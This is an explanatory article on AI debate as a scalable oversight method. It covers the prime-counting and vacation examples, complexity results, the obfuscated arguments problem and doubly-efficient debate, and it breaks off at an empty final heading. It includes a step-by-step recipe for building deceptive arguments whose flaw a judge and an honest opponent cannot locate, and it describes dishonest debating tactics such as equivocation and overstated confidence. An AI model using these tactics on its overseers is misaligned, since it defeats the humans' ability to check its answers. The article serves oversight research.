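# The obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate, and whether progress needs new protocols or more human experiments

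## How AI debate is meant to work

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge who knows less than either of them, usually a human, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the method. Debate is one of several approaches to such supervision, which researchers call scalable oversight.

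### Why direct rating stops working

Developers commonly steer an AI system by asking people which of its outputs they prefer and training it to produce more like those. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. For some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper, a person can demonstrate what to do and the system can copy it. People can't demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but they can recognise a good one, so ratings still work. Irving and colleagues argued that other tasks are harder still, because the outputs can have flaws too subtle for a rater to find. A rating then measures only how good the output looks.

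Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, compared the situation to hiring a physicist and paying for each answer according to how good it looks to a layperson. The physicist has an incentive to be lazy and wrong in ways a layperson will not notice. They also described a real case in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked like the right one in the flat video clip that raters saw.

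Rating an AI's output can also take too much effort, even for an expert. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the drafting of laws as its example. Robert Moses, who held no elected office, wrote bills that gave him great power through a few well-placed phrases, and New York's legislators passed them without noticing. Knowledgeable lawyers would have to read all of a language model's statute closely before trusting it, and that work would yield only one training example. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more current example, an AI agent that carries out a whole social science project. The agent could compute hundreds of subgroup statistics, report the most surprising one, and hand in a paper whose problem even an expert would struggle to spot. Li and colleagues use this example as motivation and did not measure how often raters miss such problems.

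### The debate game

The 2018 proposal adds a second AI system to find faults. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks as the winner the debater who gave the most true and useful information, and the other debater loses. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a system improves by playing copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs did. After training, a debater can answer questions without a debate each time.

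AI debate depends on a hypothesis stated by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up. Neither lists everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches or the weather in February. A debater who abandons a line of argument for a new one loses, and one demonstrated flaw is enough to defeat an opponent's case. Human debaters would find these rules odd, but they keep the debate short.

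Irving and colleagues tried debate on images of handwritten digits, with software in all the roles. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar, who both saw the full image, took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name a digit in advance, and on 74.4% when it did not. The debaters had more information than the judge, not better reasoning, and the experiment involved neither language nor human judgement, so it demonstrates the game more than it tests the hypothesis.

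### One debate from claim to leaf

In a recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, and the argument continues on that subclaim alone. The debate ends at a leaf claim, which is simple enough for the judge to decide directly. Irving and colleagues used counting prime numbers as an example.

The question is how many primes lie below 16. The answer is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge can only add small numbers and test one number for primality. Alice falsely claims there are seven.

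| Round | Alice's disputed claim | How she splits it | Where Bob objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is prime | 15 |

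The judge now checks the leaf claim that 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 times 5, and rules against Alice. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but at each split the counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Had she said six and split it correctly, every count would have been true and Bob could not have won. A debate about the numbers below 2ⁿ takes only n rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

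Debates in ordinary language need looser rules. Under the rules used by Barnes and colleagues, each debater supports a position with two to four claims, all within 250 characters, and the opponent raises objections. The debaters then continue on one contested objection, and the verdict on the final round decides the whole debate.

### Oracle, completeness and soundness

To prove anything about such a game, theorists need a stand-in for the human judge's opinions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle, a black box that takes a yes-or-no question and returns the human answer in one step. The judge and the debaters can all query the oracle, but none of them can look inside it or exploit how it works. The debaters' queries represent an AI system's predictions of what a person would say, and only the judge's queries count as human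 time.

Complexity theorists have long known ways for a weak checker to verify the work of a single, much stronger and untrusted machine. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems of this kind fail once the computation includes calls to a black box, or oracle. They use competition between two debaters to get around this.

They then define success with two numbers, c and s, where c is above one half and s is below it:

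- Completeness c: if the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness s: if the claim is false, Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob, whatever she does.

"Whatever" includes strategies that need unlimited computation. The prime game has c = 1 and s = 0 because nothing in it depends on chance. If the oracle's answers vary, as people's do, the honest side will sometimes lose. Playing the game several times and taking the majority result then widens the gap between c and s.

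### Why a limited judge can decide very hard questions

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how much time or memory they demand as they get longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon outruns any computer. Five classes of question matter for debate:

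- P: an algorithm can find the answer in polynomial time.
- NP: every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find.
- MA: as NP, except that the checker may toss coins and may err with a probability below one third.
- PSPACE: an algorithm can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: every "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

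Each class contains the ones listed before it. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H and asked what changes as the debaters get more turns. With no debate, H has to answer the question q itself, so it can decide only problems in P. If Alice may make one statement x, the answer is "yes" whenever some x makes H accept, written ∃x H(q, x), and the problems that can be decided are those in NP. If Bob may reply with y, Alice needs a statement that makes H accept whatever Bob replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE.

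The paper cites a textbook theorem for the extension to PSPACE, but its example of a long simulation shows why the result holds. The example works like the prime game, but over time instead of numbers.

1. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states. It must therefore finish within 2ᵐ steps or go round in circles for ever.
2. Alice claims that after 2ᵐ steps the program has reached "yes" (if it finishes early, it just waits). She writes down the state that she says it was in halfway.
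3. Bob picks the half that he disputes, and Alice writes down the midpoint of that half. They repeat this m times.
4. What remains is one step from one written state to the next, and the judge checks it against the program's rules.

If Alice's claim is true, she can give the real midpoint each time and the final step will be correct. If it is false, no midpoint can make both halves true, so Bob can always choose a false half and the final step will be wrong. A program with 100 bits of memory may run for about 10³⁰ steps, but the debate about it takes only 100 rounds. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any such debate by trying one line of play at a time and reusing the memory, so this form of debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

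A small tree built on the vacation example helps explain how one line of play can settle a question whose full justification is an enormous tree.

```
Bali is possible for this trip            (Bob picks a branch)
├── the passport can arrive in time       (Alice picks a branch)
│   ├── by the standard service: false
│   └── by the expedited service: true
└── a flight fits the budget              (Alice picks a branch)
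    ├── a direct flight: false
    └── a connecting flight: true
```

Bali is possible only if both subclaims hold, so Bob, who denies it, chooses between them. Each subclaim holds if either option under it works, so Alice chooses between the options. If Bob picks the passport, she picks the expedited service; if he picks the flight, she picks the connection. The judge checks one of the four leaves, finds it true, and Alice wins. If the connecting flight were too expensive, Bob would pick the flight, both of Alice's options would be false, and she would lose. When both sides play their best, the leaf the judge checks is true exactly when the top claim is true. Even in a tree with twenty such choices in a row, which has over a million leaves, the judge checks only one leaf.

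In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved the general result for logical circuits, which combine input bits step by step into one answer. The debaters work back from the output to a single input bit, and the judge reads at most one more bit than the circuit has layers. They also give a protocol that requires the judge to read less, in which Alice writes down every intermediate value and Bob points to one that is wrong. With this protocol, the judge reads about 23 bits for a circuit with a million components.

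### What the argument assumes

A single path is good evidence only because strong players chose it. In the prime game, one of the sixteen leaf claims was false, so a judge who tested a number at random would have caught Alice one time in sixteen. Bob caught her every time because he knew the true count in each half. For 200-bit numbers, the judge would still have little work to do, but Bob could not find the counts, because the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer will ever complete.

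The 2018 theory sets this aside by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge has limited time but never errs. Irving and colleagues listed both simplifications as matters for future work and described the link to PSPACE as an analogy. Barnes and colleagues later extended the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know what was argued afterwards, so a liar must fix every detail in advance or risk contradiction. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

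Nobody expected real systems to have such powers. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the hope that a capable model would have compact concepts of its own and could use them to navigate an argument that would be exponentially long in human terms. They came to regard this as too optimistic. If the debaters are confined to polynomial time, they wrote, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those that the honest debater could verify in full with its own resources. Completeness can fail because Alice may know that her claim is true but be unable to supply correct subclaims at every level. Bob may also know that a claim is false without knowing which subclaim to attack, so soundness can fail too. Researchers call this second difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem.

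*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input among the things debate still needs. Researchers disagree about which to work on first. Some favor better protocols, because experiments cannot fix a game whose rules let a liar win. Others favor better experiments, with human judges or trained debaters, because how well people judge and what AI systems learn when they train to win cannot be settled by theorems.

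## How a false argument can hide its flaw from both debaters

Irving and colleagues knew that the best play in a debate might take more computation than real debaters have. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that they had seen this problem in practice. When people debated in ordinary English, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that looked much like an honest one and whose flaw was very hard to locate.

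### Physics puzzles and lay judges

The work began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters understood physics better than the judges did, to simulate the gap between a very capable AI system and its supervisor. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong answer by any means the rules allowed. When the wrong answer won, the researchers worked out why, changed the rules and ran more debates.

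Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. They wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters could answer with confidence. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. A question about slinkies was a problem because the team could confirm the answer from videos but nobody on the team could explain it.

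At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with simple baselines. The workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges, who spent about an hour on each debate and could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably. The team then dropped the statistical comparisons and set a much higher standard, that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. The team published no figures for how often judges met this standard.

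Barnes and Christiano later screened their judges. Candidates had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and miss at least one question on a physics quiz much easier than the debates. This selected people who could follow an argument but probably could not solve the puzzle themselves.

### Tactics that a new rule could stop

The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers answered most of them with a new rule.

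| Dishonest tactic | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering the debate away from weak points | Structured rounds: each side states a few claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Making true claims that are misleading when put together | An extra question in every round, on which answer the claims really support |
| Using an ambiguous phrase and choosing its meaning later | Cross-examination of a copy saved when the debater made the statement |
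| Going back to the same question again and again | Recursion payments: a debater pays points to choose where the debate goes next |
| Overstating how likely a claim is | Scoring rules that punish false confidence |

The iceberg puzzle shows why the debates needed a separate rule for ambiguity. Alice, defending the wrong answer, argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement does not change, or the ice alone, whose displacement increases. Alice could say she meant the ice alone if Bob denied that the displacement increased, and the whole object if he denied that water would spill over. Bob could not reliably expose the switch in the 250 characters he had.

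Under cross-examination, Bob asks the saved copy of Alice what she meant, and the copy cannot tailor its answer to the part of the argument he will attack. If it answers "the ice alone", he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes and does not sink. If several copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so in the experiments a player who got an unexpected answer could go back to the point where the term first came up and change earlier moves.

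The scoring rule corrects an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. Her number will look better 98 times out of 100, so training that rewards wins would teach her to overstate. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by how strongly the outcome supports one debater's probability over the other's. With natural logarithms, Alice gains about 0.02 points each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over a hundred such claims, she gains about 2 points and loses more than 10.

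Recursion payments draw on the debaters' knowledge by letting them give up points to steer the debate. An honest debater who has seen an error can do this several times to reach it, then earn the points back when the error is exposed. A liar facing an honest argument never finds an error and only loses points. Barnes explained the reasoning on Filan's podcast about AI safety research (2021). When two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, the judges can only guess which accusation to follow up, but the physicists know. The rule therefore fails when the honest physicist doesn't know which one to follow up either.

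### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes ran into an early form of the problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the error. She could still offer the judge the perpetual motion argument, but the judge would have to weigh one large argument against another, which is what debate is supposed to avoid.

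An obfuscated argument has many steps, only a few of which are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. It matters that Alice, who makes the argument, doesn't know either, because AI debaters would probably be two copies of the same model. If she knew where the flaw was, Bob would know too and could steer the debate there.

Barnes and Christiano gave a general procedure for building such arguments:

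1. Start with the answer to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure it has enough substance that, if it is false, assuming it would help to support the answer.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would bring up.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. Then defend each of these two claims in the same way.

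After many repetitions, Alice either is defending a claim that happens to be true or has collected many false claims that she is allowed to assume, and she can easily argue for a false conclusion from those. She never has to know which of these has happened.

### One false leaf among a thousand

Formal logic gives a simple example. Alice wants to prove a false claim F, so she picks an unrelated statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, but neither debater knows which. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if A is true, "A implies F" is false. If A is false, "A implies F" is true, but the assertion "A" is false.

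She then splits each half again with two more uncertain statements, B and C. The arrow stands for "implies".

```
F
├── A
│   ├── B → A
│   └── (B → A) → A
└── A → F
    ├── C → (A → F)
    └── (C → (A → F)) → (A → F)
```

The false leaf depends on the truth of A and of one other statement:

| A | Other statement | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B → A |
| false | B is false | (B → A) → A |
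| true | C is true | C → (A → F) |
| true | C is false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one. Each further split likewise divides a true claim into two true halves, and a false claim into one true half and one false half. At depth 10 there are 1,024 leaves, and only one is false. Checking 20 leaves at random finds it about 2% of the time. A debate that follows a single path does worse, because Bob has to guess correctly ten times in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

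Bob does know that F is false, so he can say that "A" is 50% likely and that, if A is true, "A implies F" is certainly false. Barnes and Christiano added a rule that lets debaters give such conditional probabilities. Bob can then describe his knowledge accurately, but he still doesn't know which branch to take.

In the logic example, the leaves get longer as the tree grows and a judge would find them no easier than A itself, so it is not a complete debate. An earlier example from Barnes and colleagues has leaves that a judge can check. It is like the prime-counting game, but the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate over longer ones. Both happen to know the true total for one very long range, and Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. At each split, she estimates the count for each half and adds half of the remaining excess to each. Bob has only the same estimates,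 so he cannot tell which half is wrong. If there are 1,024 short ranges at the bottom and the estimates are good, only about 8 will contain an error. Bob has less than a 1% chance of reaching one by guessing, so the judge will probably find Alice's count for the last range correct.

### Why factoring is too easy an example

Barnes and Christiano also used RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. Finding those primes is far beyond any known method, but a quick test can show that the number is not prime. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

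Bob says that the number has a prime factor. He runs the test and gives a proof that it works, which claims that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test always identifies such numbers correctly. Alice says that the number has no prime factor. She picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that a factor seems about equally likely to lie on either side.

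Bob knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false but can't say which. If he could always tell whether a factor lay below a given X, he could find the smaller prime with about a thousand such answers, and so factor the number. As Alice splits the range further, almost every small range that the judge might check contains no factor. Meanwhile, Alice can claim that Bob's proof also has a mistake somewhere and that she doesn't know where. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be correct, but so will nearly every step in Alice's argument.

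Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments are so different in kind. Bob could explain that mistakes in such a proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. The judge could then count Alice's failure to find a mistake against her and give little weight to Bob's failure to find the factors. The judge could also refuse to accept any argument that depends on a search nobody can carry out. One reader asked why the judge could not just check every step of Bob's proof. The judge could do so for a short proof, and Barnes made much the same point to Filan.

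### When honest arguments look the same

Barnes and Christiano drew up false argument trees for three physics puzzles, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string attached to a pole. In one tree, Alice supported the false answer "It speeds up" by answering "yes" to two subquestions, each with subquestions of its own. Barnes and Christiano could see no easy way to find the flaw without reading every claim, and near the top it was unclear which half of the tree contained it. A reader noticed that in the ball puzzle, the honest debater gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and so spread the doubt evenly over the claims supporting it.

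Researchers looked for a feature that would identify obfuscated arguments. One candidate was that a false argument does not follow the reasoning that led the debater to a belief. But honest experts also have to depart from their own reasoning, because they use intuitions and shortcuts that a layperson won't accept, and must either justify these or give a longer argument that avoids them.

Length was no better as a warning sign, because the two honest trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for comparison were also long, and an error in any of a large number of claims could undermine them. One had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been worked out. The debaters disagreed so little about its leaves (at most, nearly 100% against 96%) that the judge would often need to be 99% confident to rule for the honest side. Even that might not be enough for the whole argument, since 60 independent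 steps that are each 99% certain have only a 55% chance of all being true. In the other honest tree, about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument.

In both kinds of debate, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it is unlikely to have a flaw, and another who says it probably has one somewhere. Bob can get out of this position only by convincing the judge that Alice's argument is the kind where he could not be expected to find the flaw, or that his own is the kind where she could be expected to find any flaw.

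All of this rests on the researchers' own reading of the trees. A reader asked whether they had checked if other experts could find the errors, and Barnes and Christiano answered that they had not done so systematically. That would have been the most direct test, because a tree isn't obfuscated if a fresh expert can quickly find its flaw. They also reported no trial in which judges saw honest and false trees without knowing which was which. Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this." The team had written and reviewed a number of these arguments and concluded that a person could get good at producing them with practice.

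The project therefore doesn't show how often obfuscation works, how often judges fall for it or whether it works outside physics. It does establish that people who knew the right answer sometimes got stuck against a false argument. Barnes suspected the problem would be worse in unfamiliar subjects. In mechanics she might notice that an argument looked odd, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Barnes and Christiano also thought AI systems might be better than people at obfuscation, in which case human debates would understate the danger. But AI systems might also be better at finding flaws, and the 2020 debates don't show which effect would be larger.

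### The fall from PSPACE to MA

The proof that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE relies on Bob always picking a false half. If he has to guess, his failure to expose a flaw is weak evidence that there is none. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the judge could then trust an argument only if random checking would probably reveal a flaw. This is true of small arguments and of robust ones, whose conclusions stand unless many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion required a tenth of the steps to be wrong, 20 random checks would catch an error 88% of the time, compared with 2% if there were a single false leaf among 1,024.

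"Small" means, roughly, short enough for a debater to write out in full. But if Alice can write out the full argument, the judge does not need a debate that follows one path through it. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that both sides could hand over their complete proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check them. This is the set-up of MA (Merlin-Arthur), in which Merlin supplies a proof and Arthur checks it.

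Unlimited debaters could in theory settle the outcome of a program that runs for 10³⁰ steps. A debate limited to MA can't settle it by writing out the steps, because no real debater could write that many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this loss of power as a loss of efficiency. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 to spell out in terms that a person can judge. If Bob knows which step is wrong, Alice has to spell out only that one, and the debate covers about 2,000 steps. If neither knows, they may have to go through a million.

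The practical loss is harder to judge. Debate in MA could still cover arguments much longer than a person could check unaided, provided they were small relative to the computation used to train the model. The limit matters most when a model knows an answer through concepts that don't correspond to any argument a layperson could follow. Barnes gave Filan the example of a physicist who has learned from many problems that reasoning about energy works better than adding up forces. If an opponent claims the reverse, the physicist can defend the habit only by saying that it worked a certain number of times in the first half of those problems and a certain number in the second. The opponent can dispute either count, but neither of them remembers the individual problems, and a trained model won't have kept a record of them either.

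Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions are of this sort. They thought experts can justifiably be 90% confident in a claim far more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson could verify to the same standard. This is plausible, and they said the limit had caused serious problems in their own debates. But they did not measure how common such cases are. The fall to MA also describes the worst case, in which Alice can find an obfuscated argument for the false claim she has to defend. The physics trees are the only evidence they offered that she usually can.

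### Two proposed remedies

One reader of the 2020 post suggested that Bob should start a debate about whether Alice's argument is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. Bob's reason might be that he has solved many physics problems and Alice's approach feels as if it will get messy. He would then have to prove to the judge that his feeling is reliable, which leads back to the problem of the physicist's habit. They added that the flaw can stay hidden from the judge even if the argument looks suspicious to Bob, as long as he cannot explain why.

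Another reader proposed that both debaters write out detailed arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's text. An honest debater could point to a contradiction or an unsupported passage, and the opponent would have to produce the supporting sentences. Barnes and Christiano accepted that this works and said it was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But the time it takes is proportional to the length of the argument, so it covers only arguments that the debaters can write down, which again limits the protocol to problems in MA.

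The difficulty also affects iterated amplification, a related method in which a model learns to answer large questions by splitting them into smaller ones. Barnes and Christiano said that a dishonest or unlucky split could include questions the model cannot answer, and that nobody could always tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree of smaller questions.

Barnes told Filan that rule changes had dealt with the earlier tactics but could not fix this one. She and Christiano turned to imitative generalisation, which tries to put what a model has learned from data into a form that people can inspect. Her example was a guidebook to dog breeds. An image classifier may learn to identify huskies by snow if every husky in its training data stood in snow. If the system instead has to write instructions for people to label the pictures, they can reject "look for snow"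 as an implausible description of a breed and keep "grey, fluffy and rather like a wolf". She said they had no version that seemed likely to work in practice. Other researchers kept working on the rules of debate, developing protocols that require Alice to write out her whole argument or that guarantee her a win only when a few small errors could not overturn her argument.

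## Doubly-efficient debate and its limits

The 2018 theory gave the honest debater unlimited computing power. That allows rules under which an honest language model could win only by searching through every possible answer, which no real model can do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead required the honest debater to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. They called the method doubly efficient because the judge must need very little time too. The honest debater must also write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check.

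### Alice writes, Bob points, the judge checks

The protocol starts from a procedure of T steps that both debaters know. The procedure is like a computer program written in plain language, except that some steps require a human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. Software can do the statistics, but deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgement, so that question goes to the oracle.

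If the human answer to each question never varies, the debate has three moves:

1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step, including her prediction of each human answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results it uses.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

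If Alice has followed the procedure, any step Bob names will pass. If her final answer is wrong, Bob can run the procedure himself and compare his results with hers. At the first step where they differ, her inputs are right but her result is wrong, so that step fails. The judge needs only one human opinion, even when the procedure is a meta-analysis of 400 studies that might call for hundreds.

Each debater runs the procedure about once. The computation this takes is proportional to T log T, because keeping track of a position among T steps takes about log T bits (20 for a million steps). The number of human answers doesn't grow with T. A developer training a model to write contracts could show raters a few sentences from each contract, however long it is. After training, the debate still runs but no person judges it, and the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

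In a second version, Alice proposes the plan herself and justifies it. The procedure checks whether each step is clearly correct, then carries out the plan. This version covers problems in NP, and the checks can include human opinions. The limit on Alice's work does not include the effort of finding the plan.

An obfuscated argument doesn't help Alice in either version, because Bob can work out the right verdict on every step. If she tries the factoring trick and claims that a 617-digit number has no prime factor below some X, Bob can stop her, since no careful person would call that claim clearly correct. But an honest Alice who knows something she can't justify in checkable steps would lose in the same way.

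### How little the judge has to read

Counting the questions put to people doesn't measure how long the judge spends reading. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, in total from the question and a transcript of any length, to be sure of the right verdict.

For a logical circuit with s components, the debate query complexity is at most log₂(s) + 3. For a circuit with about a million (2²⁰) components, that is 23 bits. Bob uses 20 bits to identify a component that Alice got wrong, and the judge then reads three more, which are Alice's values for that component and its two inputs. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit. The judge doesn't make 23 separate decisions, because 20 of the bits only locate the component to check.

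The judge can't do much better than this. If a judge reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2ᵏ positions the judge could ever read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so k must be at least log₂ n, or about 20 for a million-bit question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that a judge who chooses at random where to look, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

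The main theorem extends the logarithmic bound to every problem that a debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide, which includes all of PSPACE. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the calculation the judge would have made to reach a verdict, Bob points to an error in it, and the judge checks only that spot.

These results assume all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the flaw. The circuit game is nearly the same as the three-move protocol, so ordinary debaters could play it if the circuit were small enough for both to evaluate. They could not play the debates about exponentially long computations that the main theorem also covers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, along with the resources needed to consult human values through an oracle. Debate query complexity therefore measures the least a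 judge must read once Bob has found the flaw, and it doesn't help Bob find an obfuscated one.

### When people give different answers

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by treating each human answer as the opinion of a randomly chosen person, so the correct entry for a step is a probability. The debate then goes through the procedure one step at a time:

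1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The copies cannot communicate. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer for this step is yes. Otherwise it is no. The procedure continues from that answer.
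4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute the probability. The judge then puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure.

If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the result of the last step. In the caffeine example, Alice might leave out a study and say that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and he wins if the share who find a clear flaw is too far from three quarters.

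The random numbers stop Alice from choosing convenient answers. Without them, she could give the correct probability of three quarters every time and still write "no" whenever it suited her. The combined number is random as long as either debater's number is, so a dishonest debater can't control it.

Alice might instead misstate many probabilities slightly. If she overstates 1,000 of them by a tenth of a percentage point each, Bob may be unable to prove any one of them wrong, yet together they could change the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the procedure to satisfy a Lipschitz condition. If its Lipschitz constant is K, changing the human probabilities by at most some small amount changes the probability of the final result by less than K times that amount.

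Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising a yes-or-no survey in which each answer has a small chance of being wrong. The errors barely change the average, but a single wrong answer reverses the result if the summary is whether the number of yeses is odd or even. With 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of error for each, the average is expected to move by at most a tenth of a percentage point, while the odd-or-even result is right only about 57% of the time. They argue that the odd-or-even result means little even if someone asks all 1,000 people.

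The constant K also determines how many people the judge must ask. The judge examines only the step that Bob disputes, but must estimate its probability precisely. A larger K means that the procedure is more sensitive, so the judge has to detect smaller errors. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers, so the number of answers grows with K². It doesn't depend on the total number of steps, T. The debaters have to get every step right, so their work also depends on T.

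| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | unlimited | polynomial in T |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed human answers | about T log T | a constant number |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying human answers | about K²T log T | about K² |

A procedure of T steps never needs a K much larger than T, but the protocol saves human time only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. For a million steps, K must be well below 1,000. If K equals T, the judge would have to ask far more questions than the procedure contains.

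The number of human answers required is constant but can be very large. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192d² ln 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1 that is about 20 million answers to a single question, because the judge must detect errors of one part in 600. A real training run could not collect that many. A tighter proof might reduce the number, but detecting errors that small would still take hundreds of thousands of answers if opinion were evenly split. The theorem is better evidence about how the number of human answers grows than about how many a debate would need.

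The guarantee for a single debate is modest too. An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest one with probability at most 2/5. The majority result of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This makes a mathematical mistake unlikely, but the assumptions may still not fit real debaters and judges.

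### Which questions it covers

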